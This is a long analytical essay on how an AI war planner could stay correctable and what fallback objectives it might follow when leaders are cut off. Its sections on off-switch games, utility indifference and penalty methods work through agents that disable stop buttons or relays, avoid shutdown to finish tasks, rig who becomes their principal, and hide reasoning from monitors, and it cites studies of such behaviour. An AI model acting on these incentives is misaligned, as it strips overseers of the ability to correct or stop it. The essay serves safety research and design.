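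Even a planner with a fixed objective can be built to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to rebuild almost any goal so that an agent accepts changes sent through designated channels. Suppose an agent is crossing a room where it may receive a shutdown request, and we assign invented values to its options. Walking straight across and refusing any request is worth 10, and making a detour to disable the request system is worth 8. Walking straight across and accepting any request is worth only 5, because the agent may never arrive.

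Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. It then rewards the agent for each route as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Walking straight across and accepting now earns 10 plus the bonus, more than any other choice. The agent must also care only about the reward for its present action, so that it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future. Hudson found that the method worked in simple grid worlds. An instruction in the prompt also sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

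Hudson notes that the method does not discourage an action that blocks corrections if the action requires no sacrifice from the planner, a gap that matters a great deal in war. If an enemy missile is heading for the last radio relay, the planner loses nothing by letting it hit, and it saves an interceptor. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues wanted a system to obey, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it. A planner that is still unsure of its aims has some reason to repair the relay, since an answer might come through it, but a planner with a fixed objective would need a separate instruction to do so.

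### Records, laws, allies and successors

A planner cut off from its cabinet can usually still learn something about what the cabinet would want. It may have minutes of cabinet meetings, the cabinet's answers to earlier questions, and speeches about what the war was for. If the previous evening's minutes show that ministers agreed to accept any ceasefire that left the border where it was, the planner should raise its probability that the cabinet would want the ceasefire well above 40 percent, and its best guess is then that it should not strike.

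But the planner can't infer leaders' aims from records alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that any pattern of behavior is compatible with any objective, given a suitable account of how the person turns aims into choices. A cabinet that bombed a bridge may have wanted to win and chosen well, or wanted peace and chosen badly. People rule out the second explanation because they assume that ministers are roughly competent. Designers have to give the planner such assumptions, and the wrong ones would make it misread every record it has.

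Laws are easier to use because the planner doesn't have to guess what anyone was thinking. If a treaty forbids attacking a power station that supplies hospitals, the planner can rule out the attack without working out whether the cabinet would have objected. But law settles only some questions, and it usually leaves the decision to accept a ceasefire to the government.

An allied government might know what the prime minister said on the phone an hour before the attack, but it also has its own reasons to want the war to continue or stop. A planner that can choose whom to ask may choose badly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a toy example in which an agent must ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Success as a banker earns 10 points and success as a doctor earns 1. If the parents might answer differently, an agent trained to maximize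 its score has an incentive to ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker". A planner rewarded for destroying targets would have a similar incentive to consult the most warlike ally. Before a war begins, the planner's designers should fix the order in which it consults people.

The records, the laws and the ally can help the planner estimate what the dead cabinet wanted, but a successor has the authority to decide differently.

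### Fully updated deference

Learning from other sources weakens the planner's incentive to defer to the human, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their paper. In their game, the human is the machine's only source of information about the objective. If it had other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

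Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty, usually called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that can learn what people want by studying them will eventually have learned all it expects to. After that, it learns nothing new from an order to stop, so uncertainty gives it no reason to obey. A capable machine can foresee this and may resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color.

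Defenders of the approach reply that if the machine's initial guesses about what people want include the truth, and it learns correctly, then by the time it stops deferring it has learned what they want, and its refusal serves them. The objection would then apply only to machines whose initial guesses leave out the truth. That seems right, but it does not help much, because nobody knows how to write a set of guesses that is sure to include the truth. A planner might consider twenty versions of the cabinet's war aims and miss that the cabinet would have given up all of them to get back one captured city.

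In the example, the incentive to ask shrinks quickly as the planner's uncertainty falls. Suppose the records lead the planner to assign a 95 percent probability that the cabinet wanted to keep fighting. Striking at once is now worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 120 = 89, and waiting for a certain answer is worth 95. The value of asking has fallen from 48 to 6. If delay lowers the payoff by 10, the planner strikes without asking, even if the deputy prime minister has just become reachable.

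If the planner's objective is to do what the current lawful authority wants, its confidence drops when a new leader takes over, and asking her becomes valuable again. But she will leave records too, and after some months the planner may be 95 percent sure what she wants. So its willingness to stop on her order can't depend only on its uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference and access to the off switch strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them.

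Training might also produce this willingness directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a reply from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown may plausibly make a system accept correction as a stable habit. *The Veto Variable* warns that this habit might not carry over to situations unlike those in training. The loss of a whole government would be such a situation, unless the designers had simulated it many times.

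### Errors in the model and in the message

Even a planner that is very uncertain about the value of its actions can ignore an order if its designers have made a mistake elsewhere. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a single wrong sign. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, but both values are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In half of these cases, or 5 percent overall, the result is a loss of 50, which averages to 2.5 across all cases. The human can't come out ahead whatever orders she gives.

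An off button does not help if the faulty machine can choose to ignore it. If the button works regardless of what the machine believes, the human's expected gain is 0.9. But Carey shows that a machine may find a way around the button if it expects someone to press it. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

Such an error is worse when leaders can't respond, because someone in a living cabinet might have noticed that the planner was choosing strange targets and pressed the button. If the cabinet is dead, the module is useless unless another person can reach it or it can work without a human.

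The case for asking also weakens if the human's answer may be misleading. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90 percent sure its owner would like a certain hotel. Asking is worth slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 against 40. But the assistant does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer is misleading, either because of a bad line or because she does not say what she wants. Neth stresses that deferring differs from learning, because an assistant that only wanted information could hear her say no and book anyway.

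Suppose each message about the power station has a probability ε of being the opposite of what the leader wants. If the planner is 60 percent sure the leader wants the strike, waiting for an answer and obeying it is worth 60 − 108ε, which is better than striking at once as long as ε is below about 44 percent. If the planner is 95 percent sure, waiting is worth 95 − 101ε, and is better only when ε is below about 6 percent. In a war where the enemy forges messages, a planner could easily put the chance of a false message above that. Codes that prove who sent a message therefore keep out impostors and preserve the planner's reason to obey a genuine order.

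False messages may be more likely for some proposals than for others. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to let the chance of a wrong answer differ between good and bad proposals. An enemy who wants to save the power station will forge only refusals. The planner then has reason to distrust orders to stop in particular, which are the orders people most need it to obey.

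Neth also questions whether the planner would choose to learn. The argument that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Designers may well want a war planner to do this, but they would then lose the guarantee that it prefers to ask.

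Repeated decisions also cause trouble. The original game has only one decision, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds. A machine told to switch off after its first proposal can conclude that this proposal was bad and stay on to try others. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "off" fixes this, because "off" then clearly rules out every proposal. A successor who contacts an AI planner will likewise need to distinguish between cancelling one strike and ending the campaign. The post also finds that machines which fail to defer usually pause or act cautiously, and seldom carry out the action the human rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, although a pause in an air campaign can also lead to deaths.

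### A successor who knows less than the planner

By the time a successor reaches the planner, she may have spent a day in a shelter while it received satellite and radar data on the war. The original game doesn't cover this gap, because its human has all the information the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that when each side has information the other lacks, even a machine that shares the human's goals may do best by not deferring to a perfectly rational human.

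In one of their examples, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old type or the new type. The combinations are equally likely and have these values if the code runs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

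If the assistant always asks, the human does best to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code can do little harm and the human then knows, when asked, that the code is new.

In general, the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows, and it can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, remedies that seem sensible can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information has this effect. In another of their cases, letting the machine send one extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

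This result applies only if the planner knows everything the successor knows, including what she wants, so it doesn't justify overruling her just because she is badly informed. She may not know where the enemy's bombers are, but she knows whether she would accept the ceasefire. She can now tell the planner, and her answer is better evidence of what she wants than any satellite data.

The planner can deal with the rest by sending her the information it has. Garber and colleagues show that a machine able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. A damaged radio link won't carry everything, so designers should decide in advance what the planner sends first. In the power station example, she needs to know that there is a ceasefire offer, when it expires, and how long she has before the bombs fall.

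If the link fails before she has heard all this, she may make a worse decision than the planner would have. In the off-switch game, that would be a reason for the planner to act without her, because the game scores only outcomes. A constitution still gives her the authority to decide, as it gave the cabinet before her, even though the cabinet might also have been wrong.

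## Fallback objectives meant to limit what a planner does

A planner that can't reach its leaders maximizes the average of its guesses about what they wanted, but its designers can still limit what it may do. Researchers have proposed several limits that could serve as fallbacks, mostly without war in mind. To compare them, suppose that when the cabinet stops responding on the twelfth night, the planner is directing the bombers on their way to the power station, the fighters defending the capital, and the escorts of a supply convoy two days from port.

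### Stopping

The simplest fallback is to stop. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a design in which a control center keeps sending the machine messages, and the machine treats a break in them as a stop order. People can then stop the machine by ceasing to send messages, even if it has found a way to block their orders. In a war, an enemy able to jam the messages could also stop it.

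Stopping works well for the bombers if it means turning back, but it could be a disaster for the convoy. Suppose the enemy fires 20 missiles at the ships. The escorts shoot down 18 if the planner assigns each missile to an escort, but only 9 if each captain picks his own targets. If the planner stops, nine more missiles get through. Stopping would be neutral only if the captains had never come to rely on the planner.

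A handoff to the captains would help only if they had prepared for it. Critch and Krueger compare this preparation to a company keeping detailed instructions so that other employees can cover for someone who leaves without warning. They caution that a method for handing a car back to one driver may not work for air traffic control, where the humans taking over have to coordinate with one another. An air war would be at least as hard to hand over as air traffic control.

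*Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats the right shutdown behavior as dependent on the circumstances. A planner could stop attacking at once but keep defending until a human controller confirms taking over. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as defending.

### A finite list of holding tasks

The cabinet could write that decision down as a short list of tasks. If the planner lost contact, it would recall any bombers that have not dropped their weapons, shoot down aircraft and missiles heading for the capital, bring the convoy to port, and keep the radio relays working, but do nothing else. Ministers can read such a list in five minutes and argue about it, which they can't do with a set of probabilities about what they want.

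A list of tasks covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. On the second day, refugees on a ferry ask to join the convoy, and an enemy commander offers to exchange wounded prisoners. Neither is on the list, so the planner leaves the ferry behind and ignores the offer. Tasks can also conflict. If there are only enough interceptor missiles to defend either the capital or the convoy, the planner needs a priority, and the one the cabinet chose in peacetime may be wrong by then.

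A narrow task can also give the planner a reason to do a great deal. A planner told to bring a convoy to port has a reason to sink every ship within 200 miles, since any of them might carry missiles. Designers could tell it to stop improving its plan once the convoy has a 95 percent chance of arriving. But it might still build another agent that maximizes that chance, because doing so is a very effective way to reach the threshold. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this objection. The list therefore has to limit the planner's means as well, including which weapons it may use and in which waters.

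Unfinished tasks may also make a planner harder to stop. A 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, found that unfinished tasks cause some leading AI models to resist shutdown. The planner will have an unfinished task if the deputy prime minister gets through and orders it to stop while the convoy is still at sea.

### Acting only if every plausible aim allows it

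A stricter rule would let the planner take only actions that are acceptable under every aim the cabinet might plausibly have had. It would rule out the strike on the power station, because a cabinet that wanted the ceasefire would object.

The rule gets harder to satisfy as the planner thinks of more aims, so a more imaginative planner would do less. Suppose each aim has a 95 percent chance of allowing a given action, independently of the others. The chance that all of them allow it is about 60 percent with 10 aims, 8 percent with 50, and 0.6 percent with 100.

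Doing nothing can fail the test too. Suppose an enemy drone is approaching the capital, and the planner considers two aims:

| Aim | Shoot it down | Let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the capital above all | +50 | −80 |
| Avoid any clash while a truce is possible | −30 | +10 |

If "acceptable" means zero or better, neither choice is acceptable under both aims, so the planner has no permitted move. Designers could tell it to pick the choice with the least bad worst result, which here means shooting the drone down. But then its most extreme guess about the cabinet's aims can decide the choice. The planner might also consider it possible that the cabinet valued secret peace talks above everything, and would rate shooting the drone down at −500 and letting it pass at 0. It would then let the drone hit the capital, even if it gave that aim one chance in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities.

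*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that no strategy can guarantee good performance if there is no limit on what designers may have left out of an objective. Carey narrows the possibilities by assuming that people who demonstrated the task did at least adequately on whatever the objective left out. A planner could likewise discard any aim under which the cabinet's conduct of the war would have been terrible. For example, a cabinet that had ordered forty drones shot down that month probably didn't think shooting one down deserved a 500-point penalty. This would let the planner act in familiar situations, but would help less with choices the cabinet never faced.

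### Picking at random from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilization, a method that also relies on what people ordinarily do. The agent starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those staff officers would propose. It ranks them by its own objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 1, it imitates the officers. As q shrinks, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan that any officer might propose.

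Suppose the officers have 1,000 equally likely plans for the next day. One of them would burst a dam and drown 10,000 people, a harm that the planner's objective leaves out. An officer who picked at random would cause 10 deaths on average (10,000 ÷ 1,000). With q = 0.1, the planner picks at random from the best 100 plans. At worst, the dam plan is among them, and the planner picks it one time in 100 and causes 100 deaths on average, ten times as many as the officer. A maximizer would pick the dam plan every time if it ranked first. In general, the planner's expected harm is at most 1/q times the officer's, because no plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be picked by the planner as by the officer.

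*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, while someone who selects as hard as possible may end up choosing only from bad ones. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, which is hard to answer in war. Nearly all records of how officers plan come from times when their leaders were alive. One exception is Iran after Khamenei's death, when commanders' actions included the attack on Oman. If the officers' usual plan for the loss of a government is an all-out nuclear attack, limiting harm to ten times what that plan would cause gives no protection.

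The limit also weakens when the planner chooses repeatedly. Suppose officers would escalate one time in ten at each of three stages, and so would escalate at all three one time in 1,000. If escalation always ranks highest, a planner with q = 0.1 escalates at all three every time. The limit lets each choice become at most ten times more likely, but escalation at all three stages has become a thousand times more likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The planner could avoid this by picking a plan for the whole campaign at once, but it would then need a distribution of whole campaigns, and there have been few to learn from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

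Carey tested quantilization in three simple games where the score was a flawed measure of good play. Quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the score, because the maximizers exploited its flaws. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game. In theory, the guarantee holds only when there is a limit to how much better a plan can be than its score suggests. Imitating what trained officers would usually do is therefore a serious alternative for a fallback, and it is easier to explain to a cabinet.

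*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this kind of restraint is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens everything the system does. A planner that used it only as a fallback would be weakened only while leaders were out of contact, although that may be when the enemy is attacking hardest.

### Keeping options open for a successor

A planner could also avoid actions that close off choices. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of side goals as well as its main task. For each action a, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), which is how well it could still do at side goal i after taking that action. It then compares this with doing nothing:

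penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

The agent maximizes

R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where R is the reward for the main task and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

If the side goals are things that a new prime minister might want, the penalty measures how much an action changes what will be possible when she takes over. Here are some invented values for the power station:

| Side goal | Do nothing | Destroy the station | Cut its power lines |
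|---|---|---|---|
| Make peace | 60 | 20 | 55 |
| Keep fighting | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| Trade territory | 40 | 15 | 38 |
| Penalty | 0 | 70 | 9 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 150. Suppose the main task reward is 0.6 for destroying the station and 0.4 for cutting the lines. If λ is 1, destroying the station scores 0.6 − 70/150, or 0.13, and cutting the lines scores 0.4 − 9/150, or 0.34, so the planner cuts the lines, which engineers can repair. If λ is 0.2, the scores are 0.51 and 0.39, and the planner destroys the station.

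Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated side goals were enough to prevent side effects in small grid worlds. This is encouraging because it suggests designers might be able to protect a successor's choices without knowing who she is or what she wants.

These objectives fail mainly because they never penalize doing nothing. Suppose an enemy missile is heading for the bunker where the deputy prime minister is sheltering. The planner receives no penalty for letting it hit, even though she loses every option she had. It receives a large penalty for shooting the missile down, because the future then differs greatly from what inaction would have brought.

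Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, because an agent that avoids a shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it. A penalty on losses alone would let it hide from its operators. They also count it as a fault if the agent stops a pallet on its way to a person, which makes sense in a factory, where someone presumably wants the pallet to arrive. In a war, the same rule could make it a fault to stop an incoming missile. Designers could instead penalize the planner only for reducing what a leader's successor would be able to do, but the planner would then need to know who the successor is likely to be.

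The method also had trouble with an off switch. In one test, the agent would shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch, and the version that learned without a model of its world disabled it. The penalty for doing so was only 1, because the agent compared disabling the switch with a single step of inaction, after which it could still disable the switch. Comparing it with actual shutdown would have made the penalty about 250. Looking several steps ahead is one remedy. Too much caution also caused failure, since the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

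Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed λ with one that adjusts itself. Several weaker overseers score each proposed action against a cautious default. After each decision the system updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that people will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. In their tests, weak overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target rate. The guarantee depends on the cautious default being safe, but stopping would not be safe for the convoy.

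It also depends on someone observing the harm. Suppose the people who would report it are dead, and the system records each missing report as zero harm. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, λ falls by 0.05 at every decision, so the planner becomes less cautious the longer reports are missing. If λ starts at 2, it reaches zero after 40 decisions, and the planner then gives the overseers' concerns no weight. Designers could prevent this by freezing or raising λ whenever reports stop.

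### Restoring lawful authority

The planner could instead try to restore a lawful government that can give it orders. This seems like the most respectful fallback, because the planner would be working to give up its freedom to act without orders.

Suppose a planner scores 100 points for restoring a government, minus one for every hour that takes. The deputy prime minister is in a damaged hospital and could take office in 48 hours. The fisheries minister, far down the line of succession, is at an air base and could take the oath in two hours if nobody above him could be found. Installing him scores 98 points and waiting for her scores 52, so even a planner with no political opinions has an incentive to fly a judge to the air base and leave the hospital's telephone line broken.

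*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with a similar conflict of interest. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to people wearing them. It earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everyone, including the teenagers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "riggable" if the agent can change how likely it is.

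One of their remedies is to reward the robot according to who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identity cards. Similarly, the planner could be rewarded according to whom a panel of judges would have certified if the planner had only passed on messages. Another remedy bases the reward for serving drinks on the few cases in which a human checks the customer's card. A planner could likewise get credit only for a certification it could not influence, though this would be hard to arrange when the planner controls the aircraft and the radios.

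It seems safer not to score the planner on whether a government exists. The planner could instead have more limited tasks, such as restoring communications with everyone in the line of succession, in order of rank, and delivering their messages unaltered.

### When the planner does better in silence

A fallback objective with its own score can give the planner an incentive to lose contact with political leaders. Suppose the planner expects to score 40 while the cabinet is in command, because ministers veto some strikes and delay others. In fallback, it only has to defend what it has, and it expects to score 55. Losing contact with the cabinet therefore raises its expected score by 15 points. If the last radio relay breaks, the planner has no reason to repair it. It would even give up as much as 15 points to break the relay itself.

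This can happen without anyone intending it. One score may be based on targets destroyed and the other on ships that reach port, and an engineer may have set how much each counts relative to the other without thinking about radio relays.

Giving the fallback a low score creates the opposite problem. If the fallback scores only 30, the planner loses 10 points when the cabinet stops communicating. It will repair the relay, but it will also have a reason to act on doubtful messages as if they were genuine, because recognizing that the cabinet is dead would lower its score.

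### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction in 2010 called utility indifference, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, developed further. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. For a planner, the correction would add a compensating amount to its fallback score:

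compensation = expected score under command − expected score in fallback

In the example, the compensation is 40 − 55, or −15. The planner now expects 40 whether or not the cabinet can answer, so it gains nothing by breaking the relay or by denying that the cabinet is dead. The compensation is the same for every plan available in fallback, so it does not change which of those plans is best.

But indifference also gives the planner no reason to keep the link working. If repairing the relay would reduce its score by 1, its expected score is 39 with the repair and 40 without it. *Human Control* (2023) finds that indifferent agents do not prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction, and may build other agents that won't obey one. For example, a planner might hand its drones to a simpler program that has no receiver.

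The planner would not prepare for the fallback either, because the compensation offsets any drop in its expected fallback score. Suppose it sends every fighter on tonight's raid, leaving none to defend the capital if contact fails. Its expected fallback score drops from 55 to 20, but the compensation rises from −15 to +20, so the total is still 40.

The correction also doesn't remove other reasons to cut the link. If the ordinary objective rewards pressing or disabling a stop button, indifference leaves that reward in place, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows with a simulated car factory. A planner could easily have such a reason to switch off a radio relay, because the relay's transmissions help enemy missiles find the planner's headquarters, and making the headquarters safer would raise its score. The proposed remedy is to make tampering with the button require so many physical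 resources that an agent does better by spending them on its task.

The timing of the estimate matters too. Carey examines a naive version that compensates the agent with the value it expects when it reaches the shutdown button. If a planner would expect 35 at that point but could earn 38 by operating where no stop order can reach it, it will choose to operate there. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would have earned if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

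Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and that the problem was "wide-open". It was still open in September 2026, according to *The Veto Variable*. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the central difficulty the "switch problem": how to build an agent that changes objectives when someone presses a button and wants to keep the button working, but doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. A war planner's fallback objective poses the same problem, except that the trigger is silence from its leaders instead of a button press.

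The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different approach, in which the agent compares only futures of the same length and so has no preference about how long it runs. A planner that treated loss of contact this way would compare only futures in which the cabinet stays in contact for the same number of days, so it would give up nothing to shorten or lengthen that time. Hudson objects that this approach can reduce performance, and that the agent treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown order as if it were certain.

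### Corrigibility as the only aim

All these methods start with an agent that has some other goal and try to stop that goal from interfering with human control. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes an agent whose single overriding goal is to empower its principal to understand, correct and redirect it. The agent would pursue anything else, such as winning a war, only because the principal asked it to.

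A planner that aims to keep its principal able to correct it would repair the relay, even if that set the campaign back somewhat, and would shoot down the missile heading for the bunker. In one training example, the agent finds a rusty nail sticking out of a garage wall and removes it because the principal might get hurt. If the principal died and could no longer correct the agent, that would be "one of the worst case scenarios".

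The planner would value only the cabinet's control for its own sake. If the cabinet had never ordered it to protect the capital, the city would matter to it only as far as losing the city would weaken that control. In another example, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent suggests disabling him instead, but kills him when the principal insists.

Little evidence exists about how such a system would behave. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal. He has also disowned a formula he once suggested for the aim, because an agent maximizing it would have had a reason to ruin the world. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that an early attempt at this approach would make a superintelligent AI behave any better.

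The aim of empowering its leaders gives a planner clear guidance until they die. Even a 1 percent chance that the prime minister is alive under the rubble could justify moving every fighter from the other cities to the ruins, because the aim gives no weight to anything else. Once that chance is gone, the planner has nobody left to empower.

If Harms's agent no longer had a principal, it would leave a note explaining this, finish any order it was already carrying out, and make itself inactive. If the principal had appointed a successor or an interim replacement, the agent would serve that person instead. It would behave in much the same way if the principal were missing for a long time without explanation.

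Finishing the current task and then becoming inactive is sensible for a household robot that is painting a car. On the twelfth night, however, the planner is already carrying out an order to bomb the power station. If it finished that and became inactive, it would ignore the ceasefire offer and abandon the convoy. The cabinet could prevent this by writing orders for its own absence, such as recalling the bombers and bringing the ships home. But those orders would be a list of holding tasks and would have the same gaps.

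Designers could define the principal as an office instead of a person, so that a death only changes who holds it. This works well when there is a clear successor. The examples in Potham and Harms partly cover the case where two surviving ministers disagree. The agent prefers whichever instruction has less impact, and it won't remove one member of the group at another's request. If one member orders it to shut down so that he can alter it, it warns the others and then obeys. In a war, that would let any one minister switch off the country's air defense. Potham and Harms list "authority ambiguity" among the things researchers still have to test.

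The fisheries minister is at the air base and won't take the oath for another two hours. If the office is empty until then, an agent whose only aim is to empower whoever holds it has a strong reason to fill it quickly.

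## Rules and tests for today's AI agents without supervision

Companies already let AI agents work unsupervised for long stretches, and two developers have published rules for how their models should behave. The developers had jobs like writing code and booking travel in mind, but a war planner raises the same question of what a machine should do when it can't ask the person it works for. Other researchers have proposed ways to end an agent's authority or transfer it, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London has tested how language models behave when they command nuclear powers.

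### OpenAI's shutdown timer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before the agent acts alone. The scope sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London. The agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and waits for approval before booking anything.

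Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it has passed work to must keep to the same limits and obey the same orders to stop.

A timer would suit a war planner because the planner can't easily tell whether the cabinet is dead or just cut off. Its authority to attack would end at a set time, such as noon, in either case. A cabinet that is alive and in contact can renew the authority before then.

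The timer has no effect before noon, however, and on the twelfth night the strike on the power station is ninety minutes away, so other parts of the scope would have to prevent it. The cabinet could have required the planner to pause whenever the enemy offers a ceasefire. If an agent can't clear up its doubts, OpenAI also wants it to make assumptions that are acceptable across plausible scenarios and to avoid significant risks that nobody approved. That would probably rule out the strike too.

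Like any fallback that shuts the agent down, the timer could leave the convoy undefended. The Spec partly addresses this problem by saying that before an irreversible step, an agent should prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by making backups and writing down how to reverse what it has done. A planner that followed this advice would keep sending the escort captains an up-to-date plan for defending the convoy, so that they could take over at any moment.

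The rule on renewals fits a government less well. Only "the original user or developer" can change the agent's scope, even if a change would clearly serve the user's interests. This prevents a stranger from widening the agent's powers, but it also prevents a dead cabinet's lawful successor from changing them. A military version would have to define the user as the office rather than the people who hold it.

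The order of authority would also cause trouble. OpenAI's rules and messages come first, then instructions from the developer of the application, then those from the user. If a defense ministry ran a planner on these terms and everyone at the ministry with access to it died, the highest surviving authority over the planner would be a company. A government would presumably want to remove the company's authority over the planner before a war.

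OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for the models behind its own products and describes it as a target. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these models do not fully follow the Spec yet, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

The timer comes from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 29 revision organizes the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

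### Anthropic's preference for judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but says rules make sense when errors would have very serious consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model.

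All of this applies to a war planner whose leaders are dead. Its errors could kill thousands of people, nobody with authority can check its judgment, and an enemy would gain a great deal by persuading it to stand down. Anthropic's criteria therefore favor written rules for what the planner does without its leaders, even if judgment suits most of Claude's work.

Claude's constitution gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude should not resist when "appropriately sanctioned humans" tell it to stop, even if it is confident that it is right. A planner with this disposition would stop when the deputy prime minister got through and told it to, even if she had not persuaded it. But after a decapitation strike, it may be unclear who is appropriately sanctioned.

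An AI system can also lose the people entitled to direct it while others keep giving it orders. A thief might copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on his own computers. Officers might seize a ministry in a coup and give orders through the ministry's accounts. Refusing to help is a good response in both cases because the people giving the orders have no right to do so. After a decapitation strike, there may be no thief or usurper, and refusing would mainly harm the population the planner was defending, so a rule written for theft or coups is a poor rule for dead leaders. The planner may still face both problems at once, since the officers who seized the ministry might be the ones reporting that the cabinet is dead.

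Anthropic did not write this document for war either. It covers the general-access Claude models, and Askell and colleagues note that some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it, so a military planner built on Claude might have different instructions.

### Authority that lapses

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI agent carry a digital credential showing who is legally responsible for it, what it may do and for how long. Banks, companies and other agents would check it and refuse to deal with an agent whose credential had expired. They point out that agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions that nobody authorized. Their design therefore includes a separate component that checks each action against the written limits before the agent can carry it out.

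The military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that flies in mountains, where its operators expect the radio link to drop. Before launch, the operators load the mission's limits onto a chip inside the drone. The chip checks every maneuver and blocks any that would break those limits, whether or not the link is working. For an armed system, the limits would include an area, a period and the permitted classes of target.

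If the drone loses contact, it keeps its authority until it reaches one of the limits. If its commanders cancel the mission while it is out of contact, the drone receives the order only when the link returns, and must then stop.

The permitted period therefore determines how long a unit could keep acting under authority its leaders have already withdrawn. If the cabinet accepts the ceasefire at one o'clock and an out-of-contact squadron has authority to bomb until six, the squadron could break the ceasefire for five hours.

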